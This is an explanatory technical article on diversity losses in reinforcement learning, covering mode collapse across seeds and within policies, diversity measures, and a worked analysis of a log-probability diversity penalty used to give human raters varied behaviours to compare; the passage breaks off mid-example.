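# Diversity losses in reinforcement learning: giving human raters varied behaviours to compare

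## How people teach an agent by comparing behaviours, and why the behaviours must differ

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect reward. People often can't write a formula for the behaviour they want but can recognise it when they see it, so researchers show them pairs of recordings, ask which is better, and fit a reward to the answers. People can only compare behaviours that were recorded, and agents that train separately on the same task may all end up doing it the same way. Some researchers therefore add a *diversity loss* to training, a term that penalises an agent when its decision rule resembles those of the other agents in the set.

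### States, actions and policies

A small wheeled robot has to reach a charging point on the far side of a pillar. It can pass on the left or the right, and the two routes are equally long. The *state* is a complete description of the situation at one instant, in this case the robot's position, how fast it is moving, and the pillar's position. The *action* is what the robot does next, here a steering angle. A *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

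After each action the robot receives a *reward*, which is a number. For example, it might receive 1 on arrival and lose a small amount for every second on the way. The *return* is the total reward over a whole trip, sometimes with later rewards counting for less. Training aims to find a policy with the highest possible expected return. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to the field, sets out these definitions and notes that even when several actions are equally good in the same state, there is always an optimal policy that picks only one of them. Going left and going right around the pillar are equally good, so a policy that goes left every time is already optimal, and learning the other route would not increase its expected return.

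A steering angle can take any value in a range, so the network cannot list a probability for each one. The common solution is a *Gaussian policy*. The network outputs a mean angle μ, σ sets the spread, and the robot steers at μ plus σ times a random draw from a standard bell curve. The resulting distribution has only one peak, so if training pulled the mean halfway between a hard left and a hard right, the most likely action would be to drive into the pillar. Saied, Vernade and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies*, make the general point that the average of two incompatible actions can be an unsuitable action.

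Many methods for training and comparing policies use the *action log-probability*, the logarithm of how likely a policy makes an action. For a Gaussian policy with one action dimension it is

log π(a|s) = −½ [ (a − μ)²/σ² + 2 log σ + log 2π ].

Despite the name, this is the logarithm of a density, not of a probability. The chance of any exact angle is zero; the density is probability per radian, and it can exceed 1 when the policy concentrates its probability in a narrow range. With σ = 0.1 radians (about six degrees), the density at the mean is 3.99 and its logarithm is +1.38. At 0.3 radians from the mean, the logarithm falls to −3.12. The peak value is positive whenever σ is below about 0.4 radians. It also depends on the units. If the same policy is measured in degrees, +1.38 becomes −2.67, although the robot drives exactly as before. When an action has several independent dimensions,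 their logarithms add up, so for a robot hand with twenty driven joints and this spread at each, the most likely action would have a log-density of about +28. A log-density therefore has no natural zero and is meaningful only when compared with others in the same units.

### Training with PPO, and what a seed changes

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a training method that much later work uses. PPO alternates between two stages. First, the robot drives around under its current policy and records what happens. Then PPO makes several passes over that data, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than the policy's average in that state and lowering the probability of those that turned out worse. Several passes over the same data can change the policy too much, so PPO limits how much each action can improve the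 training objective. It removes any incentive to move the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. For example, if a left swerve went well and its probability density was 2.0, the objective stops improving once the density reaches 2.4, so there is no incentive to raise it further until the robot collects new data.

Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it.

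PPO can also include an *entropy bonus*, a reward for randomness in the policy, which keeps the robot trying different actions. Both the band and the bonus depend only on the policy being trained and its own recent past. If ten robots train side by side, the objective for each one does not depend on what the other nine are doing.

A *run* is one complete training of a policy, and its *seed* is the number that fixes the random draws in that run. According to *Multi-objective Aerial Collaborative Secure Communication Optimization* (2024), those draws affect the network's initial weights, the order in which training processes the data, and the exploration. With different seeds, one robot may swerve left in its first few successful trips and another right.

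Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, isolated the effect of the random seed in a simulator where everything else is repeatable. They used PPO to train a drone to hover, with five runs on one seed and five on different seeds, each lasting half a million steps. The same-seed runs produced identical networks at every checkpoint and a final return of 18.43 each time. With different seeds, no two networks matched, and the final return averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27. On a graphics processor, however, a fixed seed may not give bit-identical results, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

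The experiment shows that changing the seed changes the weights and shifts the score, but not that ten seeds produce ten different behaviours. Five drones with different weights and slightly different scores may all hover in ways that no viewer could tell apart.

### From choices to a reward

Suppose people are sitting to the right of the pillar and would rather the robot did not brush past them. The reward for arriving quickly does not account for this. The designer could try to write a formula for "considerate driving", or show people two recordings of the robot and ask which they prefer.

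Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Earlier researchers had used human rankings to train agents on small problems, often with hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts. Each *rater* saw two clips of one to two seconds and could prefer either one, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave more consistent comparisons than scores.

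The answers train a *reward model*, a network that scores behaviour. Let r1 and r2 be its total scores for two clips. The *Bradley-Terry model* turns the scores into a prediction:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1/(1 + exp(r2 − r1)).

If the model gives a left-hand pass a score of 2 and a right-hand pass a score of 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the left is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a 3-point lead gives about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

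Fitting means adjusting the network until its predictions match the choices. The penalty for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks the left and 1.31 if the rater picks the right. Picking the right also pushes the two scores towards each other.

The formula assumes that raters' mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap grows, but real raters sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, so the predicted probability of either choice never exceeds 95%. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) use the same model in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tests for this kind of learning, but caution that people may be irrational in ways the model does not capture.

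The whole procedure is a loop:

1. Train one or more policies.
2. Run them and record what they do.
3. Show raters pairs of recordings and collect their choices.
4. Fit the reward model to all the choices so far.
5. Retrain the policies with the reward model's scores as reward, then return to step 2.

In Christiano and colleagues' version, a single policy supplies the recordings, the reward model replaces the task reward, and the stages run at the same time. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) study simulated robot hands in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*. They train a set of policies for each task and add the reward model's score to the task reward.

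The loop takes little human time. Raters judged less than 1% of what the agents did in the 2017 experiments, and a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. But the loop has to be repeated as the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what it should have, because the early recordings did not cover the situations that the agents later reached. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

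### Three kinds of difference

The *candidate set* is the collection of policies or recordings available for raters to compare. It can be diverse in three senses, and a set can have one kind of diversity without the others.

One source of variety is randomness inside a single policy. The Gaussian noise is new on every trip, but it usually only makes a robot that has learned to pass on the left trace a slightly different curve each time. Islam and Huber (2025), in *Categorical Policies*, argue that a single Gaussian limits learned behaviour to one *mode*, meaning one distinct way of doing the task. This is true of a single decision but not always of a whole trip. Saied and colleagues constructed a Gaussian policy whose 128 trips, all from the same starting point, passed an obstacle on different sides. The mean action depended on where the robot was, so a small random nudge at the start could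 grow into a separate route. However, they wrote that dependence in by hand, so the example shows that such a policy can exist but not that training will find it. An entropy bonus makes the noise wider but does not include a reward for a second route.

Two policies can also differ in their action probabilities yet look the same on video. Suppose two robots both pass on the left. One holds a steady curve, while the other flicks its wheels 0.3 radians to either side of that curve several times a second, and the flicks cancel out. If the first robot's policy is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, the second robot's typical action has a log-density of about −3.1 under that policy, compared with +1.4 for the first robot's most likely action, so the two policies are far apart by this measure.

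Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, give the example of an agent that has to cross a five-by-five grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two of its paths run close to the diagonal and look alike, while a third follows the edge. A standard measure of the gap between action probabilities is infinite both for the two near-diagonal paths and for one of them compared with the edge path, so it cannot separate the two cases. Another measure wrongly rates the similar pair as more different, giving it 1/2 and the dissimilar pair 1/8. They also describe a football team with one idle player far from the ball. Random actions by that player would raise the diversity score without changing the match.

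Raters need behaviours that look different to a person, such as one robot passing a pillar on the left and another on the right. Fu and colleagues argue that people judge this difference mainly by how far apart the states are, meaning where things end up rather than which commands put them there. In the grid example they support this by appealing to intuition, though it is hard to disagree in the case of a robot and a pillar. Policies with similar action probabilities can also look different to a person. Two policies could agree on the best action in every state except the few just in front of the pillar, and that small disagreement would send them around different sides.

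So policies that are noisy or have different action probabilities may still behave too similarly for a rater to choose between them. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) observe in *PB²* that policies trained on the current reward model also tend to produce similar recordings, from which the reward model then learns little. In one of their navigation tasks, with a simulated rater, the first four answers led the reward model to favour the wrong region of the map. After twenty answers, a method with a single agent was still stuck there, but a varied group of agents had found the way to the better region.

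Under the Bradley-Terry formula, collecting more answers from raters may not help. If every recording shows a left-hand pass, every fitted probability depends only on the difference between two left-hand scores. Adding 5 to the score of every right-hand pass, or subtracting 5, would not change how well the reward model fits the raters' choices. The score it gives a right-hand pass therefore depends on how the network happens to generalise, but the next round of training will use that score as if it reflected the raters' preferences.

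If every candidate passes the pillar on the left, raters can only say which left-hand pass they prefer, and their answers won't show what they think of passing on the right, however many comparisons they make.

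## Finding out whether separate training runs have collapsed, and why

Suppose ten copies of the robot train with ten different seeds, and all of them learn to reach the charging point. Before adding a diversity loss, the designer needs to know whether the ten policies already include both routes around the pillar. *Seed-level mode collapse* happens when runs that differ only in their seed end in one or very few modes of behaviour. The designer could check this robot for it by watching ten short videos. For a robot hand with twenty joints, or for hundreds of policies, researchers use numerical measures, any of which can be high for policies that look alike or low for policies that look different.

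### Measuring how far apart policies are

The most direct measure is the distance between *trajectories*, the sequences of states and actions that policies produce. It can be calculated by starting two robots from the same point and averaging the distance between them at each moment of the trip. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the distances between the actions of separately trained policies over trips of 100 steps. Timing can distort this measure. Two walkers half a stride apart differ at almost every moment, even if a viewer would see the same gait. The result also depends on which quantities are included and in what units, so differences in wheel speed can outweigh the one coordinate that shows which side of the pillar the robot passed.

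The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the action probabilities themselves. Draw actions from policy 1 in some state, and average how much higher their log-probability is under policy 1 than under policy 2. The answer depends on which policy supplies the actions, so the *symmetric* version averages the two directions. For two Gaussian policies with one action dimension and the same spread σ, it equals

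(μ1 − μ2)² / (2σ²).

If two robots steer 0.3 radians apart with σ = 0.1, the divergence is 4.5. If σ shrinks to 0.01, the divergence rises to 450, although the robots still steer 0.3 radians apart. For this reason, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025) prefer the *Wasserstein distance* in *System Neural Diversity*. It is the least work needed to move the probability of one distribution onto the other, and here it is 0.3 for both values of σ.

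Limits on the motors cause a similar problem. Many controllers pass each command through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Two policies with means of 3 and 5 before that step, each with a spread of 0.5, have a divergence of 8. But their typical commands after it are about 0.995 and 1.000, so both robots turn the wheel almost as far as it will go.

Comparing policies also requires choosing the states in which to compare them. Bettini and colleagues use states that the agents reach, because a policy's output can be arbitrary in situations it never met in training. Hussing and colleagues pool the states that all ten runs of a method visit. This avoids most irrelevant states, but a policy that always goes left is still evaluated in states on the right, where it never drives. Averaging can also hide differences in the few states in front of the pillar that determine the route.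 If the divergence is 4.5 in 5 of 500 states and zero in the rest, the average is only 0.045.

A third approach is to train a classifier to identify which policy made a recording, then test it on new recordings. With ten policies, random guessing gives 10% accuracy. If the classifier does no better, it has found nothing in the recordings that distinguishes the policies. High accuracy is harder to interpret, because the classifier can use any consistent quirk to tell policies apart, such as one robot flicking its wheels. The pattern of mistakes can be more useful than the accuracy. If the classifier confuses seven policies with one another but never with the other three, the set probably contains at least two groups.

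None of these measures gives the number of modes. The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, comes closer. Ecologists summarise a population by its effective number of species, which equals the true number when all species are equally common and falls towards 1 as one species takes over. The Vendi score does this without needing species labels:

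1. Choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for items with nothing in common.
2. Put the similarities of all n items into an n-by-n table K, and divide every entry by n.
3. Find the table's eigenvalues λ, which show how its content divides among independent directions. For a valid similarity function, none is negative and they add up to 1.
4. Compute exp(−Σ λ log λ).

For two policies with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

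| Similarity | Eigenvalues | Vendi score | Vendi score of order 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.22 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The Vendi score stays easy to interpret as the number of modes grows. With two, four and eight equally common and completely different modes, it is 2, 4 and 8. Average dissimilarity, a common alternative, is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 in the same cases, so it rises less with each doubling as it approaches its maximum of 1.

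The Vendi score depends on how common each mode is, which may not suit someone preparing comparisons for raters. If nine robots pass on the left and one on the right, the score is 1.38, even though the single right-hand policy can supply as many right-hand recordings as the raters need. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family with an adjustable order q, (Σ λ^q)^(1/(1−q)), and recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for judging diversity because they are more sensitive to rare items. At order 0.1, the nine-to-one set scores 1.90. The drawback, shown in the last column of the table, is that two near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.9 also count as almost two.

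The score depends on the similarity function. The flicking robot counts as a new kind if that function compares steering angles, but not if it compares routes. Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality, since a robot that drives into a wall would raise the score.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, scored sets of five policies with a measure based on the determinant of the similarity table. This determinant is 0 whenever two policies are identical, however varied the others are. The researchers also watched the policies and found that policies in sets that scored above zero often behaved very similarly.

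### Why a single policy keeps one mode

A single policy can also collapse, putting nearly all its probability on one mode although others score equally well. This is *within-policy collapse*. Training does not reward keeping both routes around the pillar when they are equally good. If the left route earns 1.01 and the right route earns 1, a robot that goes left with probability p has an expected return of 1 + 0.01p. This is highest at p = 1, so a 1% advantage is enough to make abandoning the right route optimal.

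The way training updates the policy can also turn a tie into a preference. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an agent that simply picks one of several final outcomes. The agent holds a score, or *logit*, for each outcome, and an outcome's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. The *advantage* of an outcome, a, is its reward minus the average reward under the current policy. Sinha and colleagues proved that when training follows the gradient of expected return,

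rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

The update multiplies each outcome's advantage by its probability, because the agent learns from an outcome only as often as it tries it. If the robot passes left 50% of the time, passes right 30% and crashes 20%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.8 and both routes have an advantage of 0.2. The left route's term is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the right route's is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the left route's lead over the right route grows even though the two are equally good.

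The equation predicts that by the time crashes have fallen to 1%, the robot goes left 78% of the time and right 21%. When crashes reach 0.1%, the split is 90% to 10%, and at 0.01% it is 96.5% to 3.5%. With equal rewards, the ratio of left to right grows more slowly than the exponential growth Sinha and colleagues describe, because the advantages shrink as the robot stops crashing. Each tenfold drop in crashes eventually takes about ten times as much training as the one before. If left and right were the only possible outcomes, both advantages would be zero and the split would not drift.

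They also say the equation holds with or without an entropy bonus, as long as the objective is still expected return. But an entropy bonus changes that objective, and in this simple setting the new objective is highest when equally good outcomes are equally likely.

Their experiment produced a collapse despite an entropy bonus. An agent on a grid could finish at A, which 35 paths reach, or at B, which 7 paths reach, for the same reward. It was trained with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each attempt's reward with the average of a group of attempts. The agent reached both A and B early in training, but by the end it went to A nearly 100% of the time. A policy that chose evenly among the 42 paths would reach A 83% of the time, so the larger number of paths to A doesn't fully explain why the agent almost stopped going to B.

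To counteract the feedback, Sinha and colleagues divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred in the group. The agent then kept visiting A and B at similar rates. In another task, a language model proposed block structures that match a view from above, and the same change raised the share of valid structures it found from 32% to 90%. These results support their explanation, but the correction does not apply directly to PPO, which uses a learned value estimate rather than counts of outcomes.

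Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn make a related argument about PPO's advantage in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. In one example, an agent chooses between pizza and cookies, and cookies are slightly more rewarding. PPO keeps raising the logit for cookies throughout training, until the agent almost never chooses pizza. If training instead added each food's reward to its starting logit only once, a reward gap of 1 would give 73% cookies and 27% pizza.

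They trace the unlimited growth to the value estimate, the agent's running estimate of how much reward to expect. Suppose a language model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. It starts with a 50% probability of choosing each word and a value estimate of 0.

- It tries "wedding", which beats the estimate by 1. The probability of "wedding" rises to 73%, and the estimate becomes 1.
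- It tries "party", which falls short by 0.5. The probability of "wedding" rises to 82%, and the estimate drops to 0.5.
- It tries "party" again, which matches the estimate, so nothing changes.
- It tries "wedding", which now beats the estimate by 0.5, and the probability rises to 88%.

Every switch between the two words pushes the policy further in the same direction. Commenters on the post replied that the swings come from the estimate jumping all the way to the latest reward, not from the advantage itself. An accurate estimate would remove the swings, but "wedding" would still have a positive advantage until it held all the probability. The argument therefore explains why a slightly better option ends up with all the probability, but it explains less about ties. If both words earned 1, the first one tried would rise to 73%, and every advantage would then be zero.

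Turner's proposed fix compares the reward with an estimate for the particular action, so that updates stop once the estimate is right. Einhorn tested it on a small network playing the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous moves. PPO immediately learned to alternate between cooperating and defecting, which was the best strategy. With the fix, the network kept a mixture of the two, but results varied between trials, and the network may have been drifting towards random play. Commenters pointed out that an agent choosing between saving a life and committing murder should collapse to always saving the life.

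A single policy can collapse completely on one aspect of a task and still vary in another. In *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model*, Philipp, López and Triesch (2026) used PPO to teach a simulated infant, with 46 independently controlled joint movements, to roll from its back onto its front. They trained 90 policies on bodies of four different ages, and each policy rolled only to the left or only to the right. In the two older groups, however, fewer than 20% of the policies used just one pattern of limb movement, and small changes in starting posture were enough to switch patterns.

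### Why separate runs settle on the same mode

Within-policy collapse alone would not make ten seeds agree. The simulated infants' bodies are symmetric, so separate runs should split about evenly between the two sides. If each run settles on a side independently and with equal probability, all ten will match only once in 512 times.

Runs with different seeds all end up in the same mode only if something they share favours it. In Sinha and colleagues' equation, which mode wins depends on the starting probabilities and advantages. Every run on their grid starts with more paths to A than to B, so changing the seed does little to help B. The robot would have a similar bias if it started slightly to the left of the pillar's centre and had a *shaped reward*, which gives a little reward for each step of progress as well as a reward for arrival. Early in training the robot moves almost at random.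 When it happens to drift left, it gets past the pillar and receives progress rewards straight away, but to go right it must first cross in front of the pillar, which brings almost no reward. Ten seeds would produce different random movements, but probably all lead to left-hand policies.

*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) calculates how often training runs reach each solution in the stag hunt, a game for two hunters. Each hunter gets 4 if both choose the stag and 1 if both choose a hare. If they choose differently, the one with the hare gets 3 and the other loses 10. The two outcomes where they choose the same animal are stable, because neither hunter gains by switching alone, but choosing the stag together gives each a higher reward.

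Each hunter starts with a random probability of choosing the stag, and training adjusts it to increase that hunter's payoff. The probability rises only when the other hunter chooses the stag more than 11 times out of 12. Tang and colleagues' theorem therefore gives an upper limit of 16% on the share of runs that end with both choosing the stag. Solving their equations exactly gives about 1.4%, because runs end this way only if the two starting probabilities add up to more than 1.83. If the loss grows from 10 to 100, the theorem's limit falls to 2%.

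They then ran PPO with ten seeds at each of four penalties, from 5 to 100. PPO rarely reached the stag solution, and did so less often as the penalty grew. Most runs converged on the same, worse solution.

Tang and colleagues' remedy, *reward randomisation*, varies the rewards as well as the seed. They draw new payoffs at random, train a pair of hunters on each altered game, and test the resulting policies on the original. They proved that, with payoffs drawn evenly between −1 and 1, the chance that at least one of N altered games produces the stag solution is at least 1 − 0.6^N, or 99.4% for ten games. A policy trained this way may no longer be stable under the original rewards, so they usually finish by training the best one on the original game.

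Experiments on a game called Monster-Hunt show that the rewards strongly affect whether different seeds produce the same behaviour. Two agents on a small grid earn 5 each for catching a monster together and 2 for eating an apple, and lose 2 for meeting the monster alone. Zhou and colleagues restarted PPO for 20 rounds on this game and found only apple-eating. Tang and colleagues removed the reward for apples and gave the agents 2 for meeting the monster alone. With some seeds the agents then learned to hunt together, and with others to wait for the monster in a corner. When the researchers raised that reward to 5, the seeds again all produced the same behaviour, this time cooperation.

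Zhou and colleagues' other tasks gave mixed results. On each of two maps in the strategy game StarCraft II, four PPO policies won in two visibly different ways. On the paper's determinant-based diversity measure, which runs from 0 to 1, five PPO policies scored 0.033 for a simulated cheetah and 0.965 for a simulated humanoid.

### How many seeds it takes to see a rare mode

A few runs can all agree even when a second mode exists. Suppose 95% of runs reach mode A and 5% reach mode B. The chance that ten independent seeds all reach A is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the designer would probably miss B. A 95% chance of seeing B at least once requires 59 seeds, the smallest n for which 0.95^n ≤ 0.05. For a mode that 1% of runs reach, it requires 299.

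By the same arithmetic, if B had a share of 26% or more, ten runs would all miss it less than 5% of the time. Ten matching runs are therefore reasonable evidence against a mode that common, but not against a rarer one. For 20 matching runs, like Zhou and colleagues' apple-eaters, the threshold is about 14%.

Finding a hard-to-reach mode by training more seeds therefore takes many runs. In the stag hunt with a penalty of 10, each run has a 1.4% chance of success, so it takes more than 200 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Training on ten altered games would work better.

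### Ordinary runs that looked different

Hussing and colleagues found much less agreement between ordinary runs. They trained policies with two versions of *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a method that rewards randomness as well as return. The 18 tasks came from dm_control, a standard set of simulated problems that includes balancing a pole and making various bodies walk. They used ten seeds per task and two million steps per run. Both versions of SAC scored well, but the symmetric KL divergence between runs was very large. For a task in which a simulated cheetah has to run, the researchers filmed three ordinary policies from the same starting position. One began with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump.

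Their method, QED, is meant to remove these differences. Otherwise, a designer who changes a reward and sees the cheetah start to hop may not be able to tell whether the new reward or the new seed caused it. QED is based on a theorem about the *temperature* α, the weight that SAC gives to randomness. SAC trains a network called a *critic* to estimate Q, the expected return after each action. In theory, the best policy at temperature α chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α).

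The theorem concerns two runs whose Q-values differ in the same state. If α is at least the largest difference divided by some number κ, the KL divergence between the two policies is at most 2κ. Hussing and colleagues prove this by writing the log of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for an action as a sum of two terms. One is the difference in that action's Q-values divided by α, and the other comes from the totals that make each policy's probabilities add up to 1. Neither term can exceed the largest difference divided by α, which is at most κ.

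Suppose run 1 values a left-hand pass at 2 and a right-hand pass at 1, while run 2 has the values the other way round, so the largest disagreement is 1. At α = 0.1, run 1 goes left and run 2 goes right more than 99.9% of the time, and the divergence is 10. At α = 1, run 1 goes left 73% of the time and run 2 goes left 27% of the time, and the divergence is 0.46. At α = 4, those figures are 56% and 44%, and the divergence is 0.03. The Q-values are the same in all three cases, but the divergence falls because more entropy moves both runs towards the same policy, which chooses every action equally often.

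A run has no access to the Q-values of other runs, so QED instead uses disagreement between the two critics that SAC normally trains in each run. Across the 18 tasks, this disagreement early in training was a good predictor of disagreement between seeds (R² = 0.77). To measure it in a given state, QED samples eight actions, calculates the gap between the critics for each, and takes an average weighted towards the larger gaps. It raises the temperature in states where the critics disagree, and the temperature falls back to its usual level as they converge. Hussing and colleagues argue that the agreement lasts because similar policies collect similar data, which trains similar critics.

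QED cut the divergence between runs by about a factor of 100. The strictest settings reduced returns by about 5% in one version of SAC and more than 10% in the other. A fixed high temperature also reduced the divergence, but at the lowest divergence its average return was about 7% below QED's. Very random policies try actions for which the critic has little data, and its errors on those actions can mislead training. On the cheetah task, every QED policy shown started with the same wide jump.

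Raising the entropy bonus may not produce more varied candidates. In the pillar example, a larger bonus makes each robot use both routes, which makes the robots more alike. With a Gaussian policy, it may only increase the steering noise.

### What could explain the different results

The results differ most between two versions of the simulated cheetah. Zhou and colleagues' PPO policies were almost identical by their measure, while Hussing and colleagues' SAC policies had visibly different gaits. None of these studies compared the spread of behaviour across seeds for PPO and SAC on the same task, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

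The algorithm may partly determine whether separate runs collapse. If every seed starts from a similar, nearly random policy, PPO's limit on each update may keep the runs on similar paths. SAC's policy follows its critics' value estimates, and Hussing and colleagues found that critics from different seeds can disagree early in training. If they disagree about which gait is better, later training could reinforce whichever gait each run started with.

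The tasks differ too. In the stag hunt and Monster-Hunt, an agent loses points if it starts to cooperate and its partner doesn't, so almost every seed learns not to cooperate. A cheetah earns reward from the start whether it hops or walks, because both move it forward, so small early differences between seeds are more likely to last.

The choice of measure probably exaggerates both extremes. Widening a policy's spread from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the KL divergence by a factor of 100 even if the average actions stay the same, so QED's hundredfold reduction does not mean that behaviour became 100 times more similar. Some of the change was real, because the distance between the policies' actions also fell, but the visual evidence comes from a few policies on one task. Bettini and colleagues point out that the measure behind Zhou and colleagues' humanoid score of 0.965 compares actions in randomly sampled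 states, some of which the policies may never have reached in training. Every method that Zhou and colleagues scored on the humanoid got at least 0.965, so the measure was hardly able to distinguish a varied set of humanoids from a uniform one.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training PPO and SAC on the same cheetah with the same reward, using at least 59 seeds for each method. People who do not know which method produced each recording would then sort the recordings by gait.

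## Penalising action log-probabilities

If ten robots have all learned to pass a pillar on the left, a designer who wants one to pass on the right can train another robot and penalise it for acting as those ten would. The designer can calculate this penalty from the earlier policies' action probabilities, without recordings or raters. Ding and colleagues used a loss of this kind to give their raters varied recordings of robot hands. As printed, their formula can favour copying an earlier policy over differing from it.

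### The loss and the training loop

Ding and colleagues train the policies for each task one after another:

1. Train a policy with PPO on the task reward.
2. Freeze its weights and add it to a set S.
3. Train the next policy on the PPO loss plus ξ times a diversity loss, which compares it with every policy in S.
4. Freeze that policy, add it to S, and return to step 3 until the set is large enough.

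The diversity loss is

l_d = (1/|S|) Σ_i E[ −1 / (1 + log π_i(a|s)) ].

Here |S| is the number of earlier policies, π_i is one of them, and E is an average over the actions a that the policy in training draws in state s. Training minimises the total. A larger ξ puts more weight on differing from the earlier policies and less on the task. Neither version of the paper gives a value for ξ, so anyone repeating the work has to find one by trial.

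The first run has no earlier policies to differ from, so it is ordinary PPO and probably ends in whichever mode is easiest to reach. Each later run must wait for the earlier ones to finish, which makes the method slower than training ten seeds in parallel. Each update also needs the action's log-probability under every policy in S, which contains nine policies by the tenth run.

The earlier policies are frozen, so the penalty can influence the new policy only through the actions the new policy draws. But PPO trains on stored actions, and the log-probability of a stored action under a frozen policy is constant, so it has no gradient. To get around this, a programmer can either draw fresh actions as mean plus standard deviation times noise and differentiate through that sum, or subtract the penalty from the reward at each step.

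### How the penalty varies

The shape of Ding and colleagues' formula, which they do not discuss, can be worked out with a little calculus. If x is log π_i(a|s), the loss for one action and one earlier policy is −1/(1 + x). Its slope is 1/(1 + x)², which is positive wherever the loss is defined, so a small step that makes the action less likely under the earlier policy lowers the loss, as intended. The loss is undefined at x = −1, a probability of about 37%, because the formula divides by zero there.

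| x | Printed loss, −1/(1 + x) | Slope of printed loss | Alternative, 1/(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −48 | 0.021 | 0.0005 | 0.020 |
| −10 | 0.11 | 0.012 | 0.091 |
| −3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1.1 | 10 | 100 | 0.48 |
| −0.9 | −10 | 100 | 0.53 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Below −1, the formula pushes the new policy away from an earlier one strongly when they overlap and more weakly as they separate, so a policy that is already different gains little by sacrificing task reward to differ further. The push is also mainly away from the nearest earlier policy. If a new policy has x = −3 against one earlier policy and x = −48 against eight others, the near one contributes about 70 times as much slope as the other eight together.

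As an action's log-probability under an earlier policy rises past −1, the loss jumps from very large and positive to very large and negative. The loss is therefore lower for actions the earlier policy was likely to take than for unlikely ones. If a new policy starts above −1, the loss still pushes it towards less likely actions, but only down to just above −1, where the loss is very negative. To become properly different, the new policy would have to cross below −1, where the loss is positive.

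### The robot hands: forty continuous actions

Whether training meets the jump depends on how noisy the policies are. In one of Ding and colleagues' tasks, HandOver, two hands have 20 driven joints each, so an action has 40 dimensions. Suppose the new policy has the same means as an earlier one and both have spread σ at every joint. The average log-density of the new policy's actions under the earlier policy is then

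−40 (log σ + 1.419).

Ding and colleagues start training with σ = 0.8, which gives an average log-density of about −48 and a loss of 0.021. Even the most likely action has a log-density of only −28, so no sampled action can reach −1. At this spread the loss is tiny but behaves as intended.

The loss is so small that the missing weight, ξ, matters a great deal. If the new policy moved the mean of every joint by 0.8, or one standard deviation, the average log-density would fall to −68 and the loss to 0.015. With ξ = 1, that large change in behaviour would improve the objective by 0.006. For comparison, an action with an advantage of 1 can improve PPO's objective by 0.2 before the limit on updates takes effect.

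The spread σ usually shrinks during PPO training. Once it falls below about 0.41, the most likely actions have log-densities above −1. At σ = 0.3, about 3% of draws from an exact copy would have log-densities above −1, and near σ = 0.25 the average log-density reaches −1. Draws with log-densities just below −1 then give huge positive losses, and those just above it give huge negative ones. Averaging more draws does not help, because the expected loss has no finite value in this range.

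At σ = 0.1, an exact copy would have an average log-density of +35 and a loss of about −0.03. Moving the joints away from the earlier policy would lower the loss at first. At a gap of about 0.13 at every joint, the average log-density would reach −1, and a slightly larger gap would make the loss positive for most draws. Ding and colleagues give the starting spread but not the final one, so it isn't clear whether their policies entered this range.

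### Two discrete actions, and a possible misprint

For example, suppose the robot has only two actions, left and right, and an earlier policy goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. Going left gives x = log 0.9 = −0.105 and a loss of −1.12, while going right gives x = log 0.1 = −2.30 and a loss of +0.77.

- A policy that copies the earlier one scores 0.9 × (−1.12) + 0.1 × 0.77 = −0.93.
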